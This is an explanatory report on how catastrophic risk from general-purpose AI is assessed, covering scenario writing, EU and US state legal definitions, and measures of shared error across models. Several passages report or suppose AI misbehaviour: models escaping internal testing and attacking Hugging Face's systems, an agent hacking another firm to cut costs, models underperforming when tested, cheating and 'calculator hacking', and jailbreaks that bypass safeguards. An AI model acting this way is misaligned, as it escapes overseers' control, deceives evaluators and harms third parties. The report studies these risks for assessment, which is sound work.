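# Assessing catastrophic risk from general-purpose AI

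## What a catastrophic-risk assessment has to judge

A catastrophic-risk assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is a structured judgement about whether an AI system could cause very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and how likely that harm is. Companies that develop AI make these assessments before they release new products, and outside testers and government bodies check them or add their own. Laws set different thresholds for what counts as catastrophic. The assessments concern general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text, producing images and operating a computer, unlike a chess program, which does one fixed job.

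### Models, systems and the range of uses

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training procedure feeds it enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. Because programmers do not write the model's rules by hand, even its developer often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer or predict how it will handle an unfamiliar request.

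A system is the finished product built around one or more models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, uses OpenAI's products to show the difference. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. Some added parts make a system safer, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests. Others make it more capable, such as "scaffolding", the software that lets a model plan, use tools and act on a computer.

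The same model can therefore behave differently in two products. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two clinics that use identical models. One clinic's software passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other clinic's software, or scaffolding, makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before recommending anything. The paper expresses this as B = f(M, S, C), where behaviour B depends on the model M, the scaffolding S and the context C, which includes the users, the task and the human oversight. Someone who tests only M cannot work out B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference. Scaffolding that helps one model also may not help another. When the researchers gave three leading models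 the same instruction to help users check their answers, one model's score rose to the maximum and another's did not change.

General-purpose AI is also hard to assess because people use it in so many ways. The maker of a heart monitor can list the conditions in which people will use it and test it under them, but no such list exists for a general-purpose system. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) pointed out that people use these systems for many tasks that nobody anticipated, and concluded that even approximate safety guarantees were not yet possible. The systems' abilities are also hard to sort into safe and unsafe, since a model that writes working software can help write malicious software too.

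### Three routes to catastrophe

Harm on a very large scale can come about through correlated failure, through emergent behaviour or through misuse.

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if the systems were independent. Suppose that ten hospitals use AI to check prescriptions, and that each hospital's checker misses one dangerous prescription in a hundred. If the ten checkers err independently, the chance that all ten miss the same prescription is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten run on the same model and it always gives the same answer to the same prescription, the chance is one in a hundred. Each hospital sees the same 1% error rate in both cases, so an assessor cannot distinguish them by testing accuracy at a single hospital. The assessor needs data from many deployments showing how often they fail on the same cases. This is a practical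 concern because a small number of models already underpin applications in health care, finance and education. Bengio and colleagues add that models from different developers may share weaknesses, since they seem to process information in similar ways. When they wrote, however, there was still limited evidence of correlated failures among deployed AI agents (systems that act with little human supervision).

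Emergent behaviour is an ability or tendency that a model's developers neither designed nor predicted. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported that autonomous software had attacked its computer systems. Within days, OpenAI acknowledged that the attackers were its own models, which had escaped from internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #78*). A fixed list of test questions offers poor protection against emergent behaviour because its writers can include only what they have thought of. Assessors need evidence from open-ended searches for surprising behaviour, under conditions close to real use, and from close observation of what models do once they have tools and network access.

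An assessment of misuse has to judge how much a model would help a person who intends harm. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as a search engine and a library. A model's score on a biology exam does not measure uplift, so researchers compare people who have the model with people who do not. They separately test whether a determined attacker can get past the safeguards. They also need some idea of who would attempt an attack and what other obstacles they would face, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials.

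A single event can involve more than one of these routes. For example, an attacker who finds a flaw in a widely used model can exploit it in every product that depends on that model.

### What goes into a risk

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. An event with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing ten million people causes ten deaths a year on average, the same as a hazard that reliably kills ten people every year. The two need very different treatment. Analysts can calculate next year's deaths from the steady hazard's record, but the rare event may have no record, and society may not recover from it. Assessors need to state both probability and severity, because the product alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

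Four things determine how large the risk from a given system is:

- **Capability** is what a model can do when someone makes it try.
- **Propensity** is what a model tends to do when left to act.
- **Safeguards** are measures that reduce harm from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its outputs or limiting who may use it.
- **Setting** is the use to which people put the system and its technical and institutional surroundings. It covers how critical the connected equipment is, what the system can reach and what it has permission to do.

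A model's skill at breaking into computer networks is a capability. Any tendency to break in unprompted, as a shortcut in some other task, is a propensity. A filter that stops a criminal from using the skill may do nothing when the model acts unprompted. The same model is also less dangerous when it answers customers' questions in a closed chat window than when it runs with passwords to a cloud computing account.

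Testers measure these things separately. The security company Gray Swan publishes results for individual models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026, it reported that a single attack attempt on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon had a 5.7% chance of breaking the safeguards against help with chemical weapons, and a 6.2% chance for biological weapons. In a test of propensity, the model cheated in 8% of its runs on ordinary tasks. None of these percentages is a probability of catastrophe. To estimate the risk from the 5.7% figure, an assessor would also have to know how many people will try, how useful the answers are to them and what they could do next.

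*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that evidence that a system can do a task shows little about when it will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment permits serious consequences. The paper also warns that developers may never have tested their safeguards with the permissions and components that the deployed system has. A company can therefore lose some control over a model by connecting it to new tools, even if the model has not become more capable.

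### Where the practice came from

The distinction between capability and propensity draws heavily on *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. Developers at the time already tested models for bias, falsehoods and offensive language, but very few tests addressed harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The paper proposed two kinds of test for such harm. "Dangerous capability evaluations" would look for nine abilities, including cyberattack, deception, weapons acquisition and self-copying. "Alignment evaluations" would examine whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully.

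As a rule of thumb, they also proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions. The rule is deliberately cautious. Developers don't have to prove bad intent or bad tendencies before taking precautions, and safeguards and evidence of good behaviour are needed to show that the model is safe. But the rule doesn't give a probability of harm, so it can't be used to rank two models that both count as highly dangerous.

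Shevlane and colleagues concentrated on misuse and misaligned behaviour. They excluded harm from models that perform important tasks incompetently, as well as risks that depend mainly on wider social and economic forces. Those exclusions cover most of what this section calls correlated failure. Their proposals for the risks they did cover spread quickly. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out a developer's rules for assessing and managing catastrophic risk.

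### Who assesses, and in what order

Developers do most of the testing because they know how they built the model and have the fullest access to it. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that there is no substitute for this internal work. But developers also have a reason to reach a favourable conclusion, since delaying a release for more testing can lose them customers to a competitor. Outside evaluators, who may be academic researchers, specialist companies or auditors, have less at stake in the release but often work with limited access and time. Regulators can demand evidence and, where the law allows, restrict a product, but they depend heavily on what developers disclose. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make parts of it a legal requirement.

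Whoever does the work, it runs through five steps:

1. **Identify.** Assessors choose the harms that count and write risk scenarios, each a chain of steps from a model to a specific harm.
2. **Analyse.** They test the links in each chain, measuring capabilities, propensities and safeguards, and studying how people will use the system.
3. **Estimate.** They combine the results into a judgement of probability and severity for a stated setting.
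4. **Decide.** The developer compares that judgement with the risk it is willing to accept, then releases the system, adds safeguards, limits access or holds the system back.
5. **Monitor.** After release, the developer and others watch for incidents and new uses, and return to the earlier steps when something changes.

Published standards group these activities in different ways, but they all describe the process as a loop, because users invent new applications and developers keep updating their models and adding tools. The decision step has the least support of the five. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

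### How well tests before release predict behaviour after it

The whole sequence relies on tests run before public release. Bengio and colleagues conclude that such tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world, a shortfall they call an "evaluation gap". According to the OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, governments that regulate AI in very different ways increasingly agree that the gap exists and needs closing.

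Part of the trouble is that many tests do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. A model can sometimes find the right option in a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. Models can also perform below their ability under test, and some can detect that they are being tested. Other failures appear only in use. In one experiment that the 2026 report describes, researchers trained models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Testers also cannot foresee every input, and researchers have bypassed safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

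More recent work has measured the gap and narrowed it for common kinds of misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had de-identified, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates after release. When the real rate of a type of prohibited content changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. Predictions based on OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts were correct 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

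Predicting the exact rate was harder. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for the model GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming a task instead of doing it properly. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering might reduce. However, assuming that GPT-5.4's rates would be the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall, because many of them had barely changed.

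For catastrophic risk, the limit of detection matters more than these averages. Williams and colleagues set out to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems each week. If each of them had one exchange a week, a behaviour just below that threshold would still occur about 21,000 times a week. The researchers therefore still see a need for stress tests, in which evaluators deliberately create rare and extreme situations. These tests can show that a dangerous failure is possible, but they reveal little about how often it will happen.

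## Deciding which harms count and writing the scenarios

Assessors have to choose which harms count before they test anything, and that choice determines what they test. A developer that lists chemical weapons as a risk will hire chemists and ask the model how to make such weapons. If it leaves wrong medical doses off its list, probably nobody will check the model's dosing advice as carefully. Its published assessment will then contain no result on dosing, which a reader can easily mistake for a good result.

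Developers of the largest models no longer decide entirely on their own which harms count. The European Union (EU) and three US states, California, New York and Illinois, now define large-scale AI risk in law. The EU and the states agree on counting harms from weapons and from AI agents that escape control. They differ most over whether to count harms from ordinary mistakes that many products make at once.

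### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act calls large-scale risk "systemic". To count, a risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale along the value chain, which includes the companies that build on a model and their customers. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

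The Act does use a number to decide which models to cover. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations (FLOP), single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. This threshold is only a rough guide to danger because it is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, not on what the model can do.

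The Act's obligations are binding but general. The European Commission therefore appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice, which sets out one detailed way to meet them. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web edition, dates the final version July 10, 2025. Companies choose whether to sign. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

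The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risk, along with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these obligations. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or to consider measures of capability as well.

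Under the Code, a company must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on power or water systems.
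- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The company must also search for other risks. It starts by listing possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to democratic processes and harm to animal welfare. The company compiles the list using past incidents, what it knows about similar models and information from the EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies.

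The company then examines each candidate harm. The Code names three essential characteristics, the three parts of the Act's definition, and six contributing ones, such as how fast the harm could unfold, whether anyone could reverse it and whether it grows with the number of users. The company also considers what could cause the harm. The Code lists dozens of possible sources, including a model's skill at hacking, its unreliability, the tools it can use and the amount of human oversight.

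Each risk the company identifies this way goes through the rest of the assessment, from writing scenarios to monitoring after release. The Code has separate rules for deciding whether the resulting risk is acceptable. If the company drops a harm from the list, it does none of this work for that harm, so a reviewer should read the reasons for dropping it as closely as the test results.

### Catastrophic risk in three US states

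California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk in several parts. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The developer's work on the model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

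- give expert-level help to someone creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so an incident that killed 10 people and seriously injured 45 others would pass the threshold with a total of 55. The law excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere, and risks from lawful federal government activity. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

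Legislators could have chosen a different number. An earlier draft of SB 53 used more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's comparison, gives a similar threshold for New York's original law of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

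New York has since adopted California's definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same casualty and damage thresholds and covers the same three kinds of conduct. But developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours under New York's law, whereas California generally allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules to implement the law.

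Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with a law that also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The main addition is a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts the audits in 2028 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Under that text, the auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, and the audit does not add any harms to the definition.

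### Three cases under both definitions

Three invented cases show what the wording includes and leaves out. In each, the model is large enough for both the EU and the state laws to apply.

In the weapon case, a small group uses a model to work out how to make a nerve agent, releases it in a railway station and seriously injures 300 people. This fits California's definition if the model gave expert-level help. The developer's best objection would be that the group could have found much the same information in a library or on an ordinary website. In the EU, this is a CBRN risk, which every signatory of the Code must assess.

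In the agent case, a company leaves an AI agent unattended over a weekend with the task of cutting the company's computing costs. The agent breaks into another firm's systems and destroys its customers' data. California's definition covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and the agent may also have evaded its user's control, but the damage still has to exceed $1 billion. Suppose the lost data and ruined equipment are worth $900 million, and the victim's shares lose another $3 billion. The lost share value doesn't count, so the incident falls short of the threshold. The Code has no such threshold, and a signatory would have to consider the case under both cyber offence and loss of control.

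The California definition appears to exclude a variation on the agent case in which a criminal directs the agent at every step and the attack shuts down a water system, killing 60 people. The model has human oversight, from the criminal, and has not evaded its user's control. The clause on expert help doesn't apply either, because it covers only CBRN weapons. Yet the law's opening findings mention AI-enabled hacking as a concern. The Code's description of cyber offence, by contrast, clearly includes models that make such attacks easier for people.

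In the hospital case, 40 hospitals use prescribing tools from five software vendors, all of which build on the same model. The model recommends too much of a blood thinner for patients with weak kidneys. Over six months, 200 patients die, an average of five per hospital. That is less than one death a month at each, so no single hospital has much reason to suspect its software.

The death toll is four times California's threshold of 50, but the case faces two other obstacles. One is that SB 53 requires the harm to arise from a single incident. The law does not define "incident" on its own, so a lawyer could argue that one flaw in one model is one incident, or that 200 patients in 40 hospitals are 200 incidents.

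The list of conduct is the more serious obstacle. The model made a dosing mistake; it did not help to make a weapon or evade anyone's control. A doctor who made an honest mistake like this might face a negligence claim but would not normally be guilty of murder or assault. If doctors or pharmacists approved the doses, the model also had some human oversight. The hospital case therefore appears to fall outside California's definition even if a court treats all 200 deaths as one incident. New York and Illinois use the same list, so the result there should be the same.

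This affects reporting as well as testing. California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, which involve harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths from loss of control of a model, access to a model's weights, or deception of its developer. A dosing error fits none of these, so the law would apparently not require the developer to report the deaths.

In the EU the answer is less certain. The hospital case is not one of the four mandatory risks, so it counts only if the developer identifies it in the wider search. Much of the Code supports including it. Public health is one of the five types of risk, and the Code lists unreliable performance, weak human oversight and large numbers of users among the possible sources. The error also spreads along the value chain, from the developer to five vendors and then to 40 hospitals.

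The difficulty is the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. A developer could argue that a much weaker model might make the same dosing error, and that the deaths resulted from the hospitals' reliance on a single model. The reply is that hospitals would not have trusted a much weaker model with prescriptions, so the danger exists only because the model is so capable. In their statement, the experts who led the drafting wanted the Commission to make clear that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. On that strict reading, the hospital case may well not qualify.

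Under the Code, if a signatory learns that its model was involved in an incident that led, even indirectly, to a person's death, it must send the authorities an initial report within ten days. A European developer might therefore have to report the first death in the hospital case without having had to assess the risk in advance.

### Arguments for and against a narrow definition

A narrow definition gives developers something definite to test. Chemists can design an experiment to test whether a model helps people make nerve agents, but nobody can design one to test whether it might kill 51 people in some unspecified way. Clear limits also make penalties fairer, because developers need to know what "catastrophic risk" covers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that makes a misleading statement about such risk. Supporters of a narrow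 definition can add that other laws, such as those on medical devices and negligence, already deal with dosing errors.

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, praises SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of approval before release. It is mainly about which companies and models the law covers, and much less about which harms. It also criticizes the fixed compute threshold, estimating that algorithms often double in efficiency about every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model in four years with one-eighth of the computation, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations. California's law would not cover that model, though it would still exceed the EU's threshold.

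A clear definition is also not enough to make a law enforceable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that California has no systematic way to verify that companies comply and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The yearly audits in Illinois address part of this problem.

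The main argument against the narrow definition is that it leaves out harms legislators knew about. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, warned that widespread use of a few models could expose health care and finance to systemic failures if one of those models had a flaw. The hospital case fits that description well. The same analysis explains that the bill's authors had narrowed several definitions to meet objections and had folded a separate term, "dangerous capabilities", into "catastrophic risk".

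The government also learns less about a harm that is left out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. But it will produce little evidence about shared errors in hospitals if developers have no duty to assess or report them. The law's required yearly review will not necessarily correct this, because it covers the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" but not the definition of "catastrophic risk".

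A broad definition also has drawbacks. The Code's examples are broad and set no minimum level of harm, so two careful companies could produce quite different lists. The AI Office would then struggle to show that either list was wrong.

The thresholds in California's definition, 50 people and $1 billion, are easy to measure and would work as well for dosing errors as for nerve gas. But the definition's list of conduct excludes the hospital case. The list helps testers know where to look, and a legislature could keep that benefit and close the gap by adding a fourth item, such as repeated errors from one model in critical services. Until then, an assessor can treat the legal definition as a minimum and write scenarios for other harms that seem plausible for the model's actual customers.

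### How to write a risk scenario

A risk scenario turns a general worry, such as "AI could cause deaths in hospitals", into a chain of events that people can check. The Code requires scenarios for every risk a company identifies, but the company decides how many to write and how detailed to make them. A useful scenario includes who or what starts the chain, the steps that follow, the barriers that could stop them, the harm at the end, and the evidence for or against each step.

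The weapon scenario starts with an actor. The writer should describe the group's skills, money and equipment, because a model that doesn't help a trained chemist may help a beginner a great deal. The agent scenario has no malicious actor, so the writer describes a trigger instead, such as a task that the agent can finish sooner by breaking into another company's server.

Each step in a scenario should be an event that either happens or does not. "The model assists the group" is too vague, because almost any answer would count as assistance. "The model corrects an error in the group's method that the group could not have found without it" is specific enough for testers to design an experiment to test it.

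Barriers include the model's refusals, limits in other software, human checks and physical obstacles such as the difficulty of buying chemicals. For each one, the writer should record who is responsible for it and whether it would work against the failure in the scenario.

The writer of a scenario needs to express the harm as a number over a period of time, so that an assessor can compare it with other scenarios and with legal thresholds. The writer also notes what evidence would make each step in the scenario more or less likely. If there is strong evidence that one step cannot happen, the assessor can rule out that scenario and consider other ways the same harm could occur.

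Scenarios also determine how testers set up their experiments. Under the Code, testers must work at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would. They must also give the model tools and software like those it will have in real use. For the hospital case, that means testing the model inside a prescribing tool with realistic patient records.

### The hospital case as a scenario

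The trigger in the hospital case is a routine model update. The old version lowered the dose of the blood thinner for patients with weak kidneys, who clear the drug slowly. The new version often does not lower the dose. The table shows how the error passes from the developer to the patients.

| Step | What could stop it | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases an update that gets the dose wrong for patients with weak kidneys. | Tests before release | Results for the old and new versions on the same set of dosing problems |
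| Five vendors pass the update on to 40 hospitals. | Vendors' own tests, or a trial in a few hospitals first | Records of which tools use the model and how quickly they receive updates |
| The tools recommend the wrong dose. | Dose limits in the hospital's software | Tests of each complete tool, with its limits switched on |
| Doctors and pharmacists accept the recommendation. | A human check of each prescription | Trials with deliberate errors, to see how many the staff catch |
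| Patients receive too much of the drug, and some die. | Blood tests and prompt treatment | Medical studies and hospital records of past overdoses |
| Nobody connects the deaths for six months. | A shared system for reporting incidents | The time that hospitals took to trace earlier software errors |

Writing down the steps shows that one barrier is weaker than it looks. Hospital software may block unusually large doses, but a simple upper limit would let this wrong dose through because it is normal for a patient with healthy kidneys. A busy pharmacist might also let it through because the number looks familiar. Only a check that accounts for the patient's kidney function would catch the error.

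Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. Suppose the tools make 10,000 wrong recommendations in six months, or 250 per hospital. If staff catch 80% of them, 2,000 patients receive the wrong dose. If one in ten of those patients dies, the total is 200 deaths. If staff caught 95% instead, 500 patients would receive the wrong dose and 50 would die. The number of deaths therefore depends heavily on how many errors staff catch, which the developer cannot measure by testing the model alone.

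A hospital might try to strengthen the check by adding a second AI tool to review each prescription. If both tools run on the same model, the second may well approve the same wrong dose as the first. The assessor should then give the second tool little or no credit as a barrier until somebody has tested the two together.

Much of the evidence also lies outside the developer. The developer can compare the old and new models, but the vendors know how their tools use the model, and the hospitals know how often staff overrule a recommendation. The Code encourages developers to cooperate with the companies that build on their models. It lists literature reviews, incident databases, expert interviews and surveys among the ways to gather background information, and all of these could help with the later steps in the table. But signatories only have to document what they know about how their models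 fit into other products.

The scenario also assumes that all five vendors' tools make the same mistake, which may be wrong. Some vendors' software may present the kidney results in a way that leads the model to the right dose. If each vendor supplies eight hospitals and only one vendor's tools make the mistake, the estimate falls from 200 deaths to 40. To test this assumption, someone has to run the same patient records through all five tools and compare the mistakes.

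## Measuring whether AI models make the same mistakes

In the hospital case, the number of deaths depends on whether five vendors' prescribing tools make the same mistake. As with the ten hospitals that each missed 1% of dangerous prescriptions, an assessor cannot determine this from error rates alone. If two tools are tested on the same 1,000 patient records and each recommends a wrong dose for 50 of them, both have an error rate of 5%, whether they err on the same patients or different ones. The assessor has to compare the tools' answers record by record.

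### Three measures of shared error

Suppose the two tools both err on 20 of the 1,000 records and recommend the same wrong dose on 15 of those 20. An assessor can describe this result with three numbers.

The joint error rate is the share of all cases on which both tools err, which is 2% here. If the tools erred independently, it would be 5% × 5% = 0.25%, or two or three records. It would reach its maximum of 5% if both tools erred on exactly the same patients.

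Agreement on errors is the share of joint errors on which the tools give the same wrong answer, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. This matters most when one tool checks another, because the same wrong dose from both tools looks like confirmation to a pharmacist, who would at least be alerted to a problem if the doses differed.

The correlation of errors, written ρ (rho), measures how far the overlap departs from chance. It is 0 if the tools err independently and, when their error rates are equal, 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and J is the joint error rate, then:

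ρ = (J − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

For these tools, ρ = (0.02 − 0.0025) / 0.0475, or about 0.37.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the same relationship in a rearranged form:

J = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. A low correlation therefore does not make a pair of tools safe. Two tools that each err on 30% of records would both err on 9% of them even if their errors were uncorrelated.

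### How often models agree on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison so far, covering more than 350 language models. Most of its data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard questions. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the rate of agreement was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random picks, which would match less often there because most of the questions had ten options.

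More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in a model's accuracy was associated with about 5 percentage points more agreement on errors, while sharing a developer was associated with only about 2 points more. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

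A baseline that assumes models pick wrong answers at random is easy to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a stricter baseline. For each pair of models, it estimates from all the other models how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. This helps an assessor judge whether two models are unusually alike. To judge whether one model can catch another's mistakes, the assessor needs the raw rate at which their wrong answers coincide, because a tempting mistake does as much damage as any other.

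Shared errors also distort grading. Developers often use one model as a "judge" to mark another model's answers. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than the judges themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would make the same mistake. The effect was often strongest for models from the judge's own developer. If an assessor relies on an AI judge to score a safety test, any errors the judge shares with the tested model will be missing from the results.

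The researchers also simulated hiring to study algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones. Up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants for a job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If all 20 had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When the firms used various language models, about 20% received none.

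Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so not every shared rejection was an error. Another simulation found an advantage in monoculture. When each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better if every firm used the same model, because favoured applicants had more offers to choose from.

### How many independent opinions a group provides

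People often average several models' answers, or take a vote, in the hope that individual errors will cancel out. Correlation limits how much cancels. Suppose that N models have errors with the same variance, σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and that every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of N variances, each equal to σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by N, which divides its variance by N²:

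Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

If the models are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance falls to σ²/N. The effective number of independent judges is the number of independent models whose average would have the same variance as the real group's:

Effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For three models with a correlation of 0.77, this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.77, or about 1.3.

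The average correlation of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known, so the models might have seen some answers in training. When Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three models were correct and extremely confident, the average correlation rose only slightly, to 0.78. The paper puts the effective number of forecasters at about 1.3, but that is the ceiling for an unlimited number of such models, and the correct figure for three is slightly lower.

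The correlation does not prove that the models share a bias. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that did not as 0. The outcome is the same for every model, so a surprising event pushes all their errors in the same direction. For example, if two forecasters' predictions vary independently around 50%, typically by 10 percentage points, on events that happen half the time, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.96 even though they share no bias. Spiro's result does show that averaging the three models removes little error. To learn how much of the remaining error comes from shared flaws, researchers would need to compare the models with individual people on the same questions. The paper cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research.

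Spiro also looked for signs that the models' mistakes had spread to people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts over that period, but they also moved towards the eventual outcomes. After accounting for the outcomes, Spiro found no statistically significant influence from the models. The test was weak, with only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason than most people to copy the models' forecasts.

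Adding models to a panel does not necessarily make its judgments more accurate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation of their errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. In a simulation with equally accurate but independent judges, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

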